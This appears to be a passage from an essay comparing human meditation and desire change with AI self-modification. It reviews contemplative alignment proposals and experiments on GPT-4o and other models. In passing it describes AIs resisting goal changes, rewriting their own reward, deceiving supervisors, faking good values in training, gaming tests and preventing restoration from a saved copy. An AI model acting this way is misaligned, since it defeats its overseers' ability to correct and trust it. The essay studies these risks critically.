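A self-modifying AI could also remove its pride. Byrnes says in a footnote that he thinks his plans would survive self-modification if they work at all, but that he has not considered this carefully. He also describes a "value drift dilemma" for programmers. If they do not fix some of the AI's values, such as its opposition to torture, they cannot predict what it will want once its knowledge and technology have changed. If they do fix them, the AI cannot improve morally and may fail in circumstances they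 never imagined. He leans towards leaving values unfixed, as they are in human societies, and trusting the AI to look ahead and protect what it cares about. An agent with a long-term goal usually has a reason to resist changes to that goal, since its changed self would stop pursuing it, but this resistance protects bad goals as well as good ones.

### Building in the insights of meditators

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues argue that rules imposed from outside will fail once an AI is cleverer than the people who wrote them. They propose building four Buddhist principles into how the system represents itself and the world.

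| Principle | In meditation | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Steady, non-judgmental awareness of one's own mind | Monitor its own reasoning for new goals and biases |
| Emptiness | Seeing beliefs, goals and values as approximate and dependent on context | Hold goals as open to revision, with none absolute |
| Non-duality | Loosening the division between self and other | Model itself and its surroundings as one system |
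| Boundless care | Wishing all beings well without favourites | Treat other beings' suffering as a sign that it has gone wrong |

Developers could write these principles into the document that guides a model's training, reward the model for reasoning in accordance with them, or design new kinds of AI around them. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* makes the related suggestion that an AI might solve problems out of joy or compassion, as people who are content with "just being" do. This resembles the Buddhist distinction between craving and the wish to act, though the post describes the difference between craving and preferring as confusing.

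Emptiness seems the riskiest of the four principles. An AI that holds every goal lightly is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them, but it may also hold lightly the goal of caring for people. Laukkonen and colleagues expect an AI that understands how beings depend on one another to care about them naturally. Their reasoning is close to Śāntideva's and has the same gap, because someone can accept the premises and still care about nobody. Non-duality has risks too. The man whose sense of self grew to include his meditation cushion felt trampled on when people walked near it, and an AI that did not separate itself from its users might treat their property as its own.

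Laukkonen and colleagues cite Luberto's and Kreplin's meta-analyses as suggesting that meditation can raise compassion, perhaps beyond ordinary human levels. This is a generous reading of the evidence, since Kreplin's team rated none of the trials it reviewed as strong. Laukkonen's team acknowledges the field's methodological problems and the existence of sinister gurus. It replies that engineers could build the insights of meditation into an AI's basic picture of the world, so that the AI could not misuse them as such gurus do, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

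Their own experiment tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit dangerous or offensive answers. The model received each request either unchanged or with one of six contemplative instructions, and another language model scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the instructions produced significantly safer answers than the unchanged requests, and an instruction combining the principles did especially well.

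Laukkonen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers after Buddhist instructions with its answers to unchanged requests, which served as a control much like the waiting list in a meditation trial. To show that the Buddhist content mattered, they would also have needed an active control, such as answers given after an instruction to think carefully about safety. The model that scored the answers may also have favoured those that sounded compassionate. Most importantly, an instruction changes the model's input but not the model, so GPT-4o will answer as it did before once the instruction is removed. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about lasting motivation. Laukkonen and colleagues call it a pilot and hope to move on to methods that change the system itself. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026), which proposes a framework for such tests in mental health, says it is still hard to assess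 whether contemplative principles improve AI behaviour across different situations.

### Introspection and selflessness

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers people who use brain implants to become far more intelligent. It argues that "value stability scales with introspection", and that because people can observe their own motives, they should be able to steer changes in their values better than a laboratory can steer changes in an AI. The post concedes that most people do badly at this when they are newly powerful, but suggests that few try and that fewer understand how reward works in their brains.

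The human evidence gives little support to the claim about introspection. The cocaine users did not notice what they wanted, the ReSource trainees were poor judges of how much kinder they had become, and Martin's retired doctor missed his own distress. These people may have lacked skill, but the doctor was in a state that people reach after years of looking inwards. Better instruments might help more than further practice. Developers can record all of an AI's internal activity, whereas no meditator can record all of their own, although this activity is harder to understand than to record.

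In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, thinks evolution has built into people the conviction that they are separate, lasting selves, and that an AI need not inherit it. He imagines digital minds that regularly split into copies and merge again, keeping their memories. The question of whether "I" will survive would mean little to them. He sees no reason to expect a mind that had fully outgrown the idea of a self to want to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI far beyond human level were like this, the runaway self-improvement that some people fear would stop.

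Shanahan says that reliable evidence of people who have lost their sense of self is scarce. Martin's later interviews describe people who seem to have reached something like this state, and they went on studying, sitting on boards and supporting the same politics. So losing the sense of self does not seem to remove people's reasons for acting. An AI without a sense of self could still upgrade itself because it wanted to cure more patients. Shanahan, who is exploring a possibility and makes no predictions, also allows that an AI might improve itself before it lost the idea of a self, and that destructive AIs might never lose it.

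### Rewriting the source of reward

People who meditate or live as renunciants mostly change learned desires and leave the underlying drives intact. A monk who no longer wants whisky or promotion still gets hungry, and other people's misery probably still affects him. This limits how far a practice can go wrong. The woman who came home from her retreat was appalled that she had never called her brother. She could hardly have felt that if the retreat had removed her ability to care about him.

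An AI that could rewrite its own reward function would have no such protection. It could delete Sympathy Reward, or give itself the highest possible score whatever happened. (A language model stops receiving rewards when its training ends, so it would have to retrain itself or train a successor.) *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a patient who discovered that her brain electrode caused erotic feelings and pressed the button until she neglected all her obligations. Dopamine medicines, which also act directly on the brain's reward system, have given Parkinson's patients compulsions they never chose. Both cases are discouraging, and they are better guides to this kind of self-modification than meditation is.

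According to the post, traps like the electrode are less dangerous than they look, because someone who only presses a button cannot do much else. The post presents changes that leave a mind fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, as a greater concern.

The ability to edit drives makes self-modification riskier in AIs than in humans. It also lets programmers leave out spite, which monasteries cannot do with people, but this helps only while the programmers control the editing. The human record matters less if *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is right that an AI's motives need not resemble ours, provided they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Even then, according to the post, other problems would remain, such as AIs that fake good values during training.

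### Fast changes and saved copies

The ReSource trainees became slightly more altruistic after three months of practice, and when someone gradually turns cold, a husband or colleague has time to notice. An AI could change much faster. It might modify itself 100 times in a week, which a person is unlikely to do in a lifetime. If each change preserved 99 percent of the AI's concern for others, every version would be almost exactly like the one before and might approve of the next change. After 100 changes, though, only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, of the original concern would remain.

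Developers can keep an exact copy of an AI system before it changes and could restore it in minutes, whereas compulsions caused by a Parkinson's drug may take months to fade after the patient stops taking it. Developers could also run changed and unchanged copies on the same tasks, which would give them a better control group than any meditation trial has had.

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a mind that modifies itself should leave behind an earlier version with the power to undo the change. A much older version could advise the more recent ones, which would help with gradual drift by comparing the latest version with the original. This is better than asking the woman in her sixth month of retreat whether she approves of what she has become, because her earlier self could not be there to disagree. But the earlier version may not understand what the new one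 has learned, and the commenter notes that this works much better if the new version is honest with it.

It is unclear whether being able to restore an old copy makes self-modification safer in AI systems than in humans, because that depends on who controls the copies and what the AI does before it is restored. For a model that developers test in isolation, being able to go back probably outweighs the danger of faster change. For an AI already acting in the world, restoring an old copy would not undo what the modified version had done, and the modified version might prevent the restoration.

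### Power over everyone else

Most people who change their desires live among others who can restrain them. While Ameisen was treating himself, he still had colleagues who could have stopped him from practising medicine if he had become reckless. Revered teachers with no effective supervisor often lacked that restraint, and several abused their students.

Today's AI systems are in some ways under closer supervision than any Zen master, since their developers can read what they write and switch them off. But an AI much more capable than its supervisors could deceive them, and one that learned to seek their approval might tell them only what they wanted to hear. The AI case therefore becomes riskier as systems become more powerful, and studies of ordinary meditators, who have little power over anyone, are a poor guide to how a powerful AI would behave.

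### Volunteers and traditions

People who take up compassion meditation usually want to be kinder already, and they learn what kindness is from the tradition they practise in. According to the amplifier view, this desire and teaching may explain much of their improvement. An AI could start with very different values, and strengthening them would be dangerous if they were bad.

*Endogenous alignment* compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can teach a one-year-old not to hit because children have instincts that make them teachable. An AI will have an equivalent only if its developers supply it. A language model can learn to describe compassion perfectly without being motivated by it, even though it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what Buddhists and Stoics wrote about how to live.

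Unlike monasteries, developers can make many versions of a system, test them all and keep only the best. That could produce an AI with better values than most human volunteers have, or one that is merely good at passing tests. It is therefore unclear whether this difference makes self-modification safer or riskier in AI than in humans.

### Asking a model what it would become

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) studied how much models' stated beliefs can change. They gave eight models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and another with 42 questions on topics such as human nature and morality. A 171-word contemplative instruction changed answers on more than half of the positions in the second questionnaire. The largest changes matched the instruction's outlook, so the models may partly have been repeating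 it. The instruction also made their responses to dangerous requests safer.

In another experiment, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages. Several models drifted into what researchers call the "spiritual bliss" state, thanking each other and making increasingly mystical remarks. Models gave safer answers after these conversations, and those that had reached the bliss state gave the safest answers. This is closer to self-modification than the contemplative instruction, because the copies influenced each other. But as Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out, a conversation does not alter a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.

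Training can change how an AI model describes the world. After Meta trained Llama 3.1 further, the model described the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the original version did. The further training was meant to make the model a better assistant, so the gloomier descriptions were probably a side effect, as compulsive gambling can be for Parkinson's patients who take dopamine drugs.

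These experiments did not ask the models to choose a change in their values or predict its effects. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research by F. J. Binder and colleagues (2024) in which language models learned to predict their own answers better than an outside observer could. Researchers could extend this by describing planned training to a model and asking how it would behave afterwards when helping someone meant giving up its own points. They could then give some copies that training and others harmless training, and compare each copy's behaviour with the prediction. Researchers should then ask both the untrained original and the trained copies whether to keep the change, and show each side the other's reasons. If a model failed to predict that the training would make it more selfish, and its trained copies favoured keeping the change, developers would have good reason not to let it choose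 its own values.
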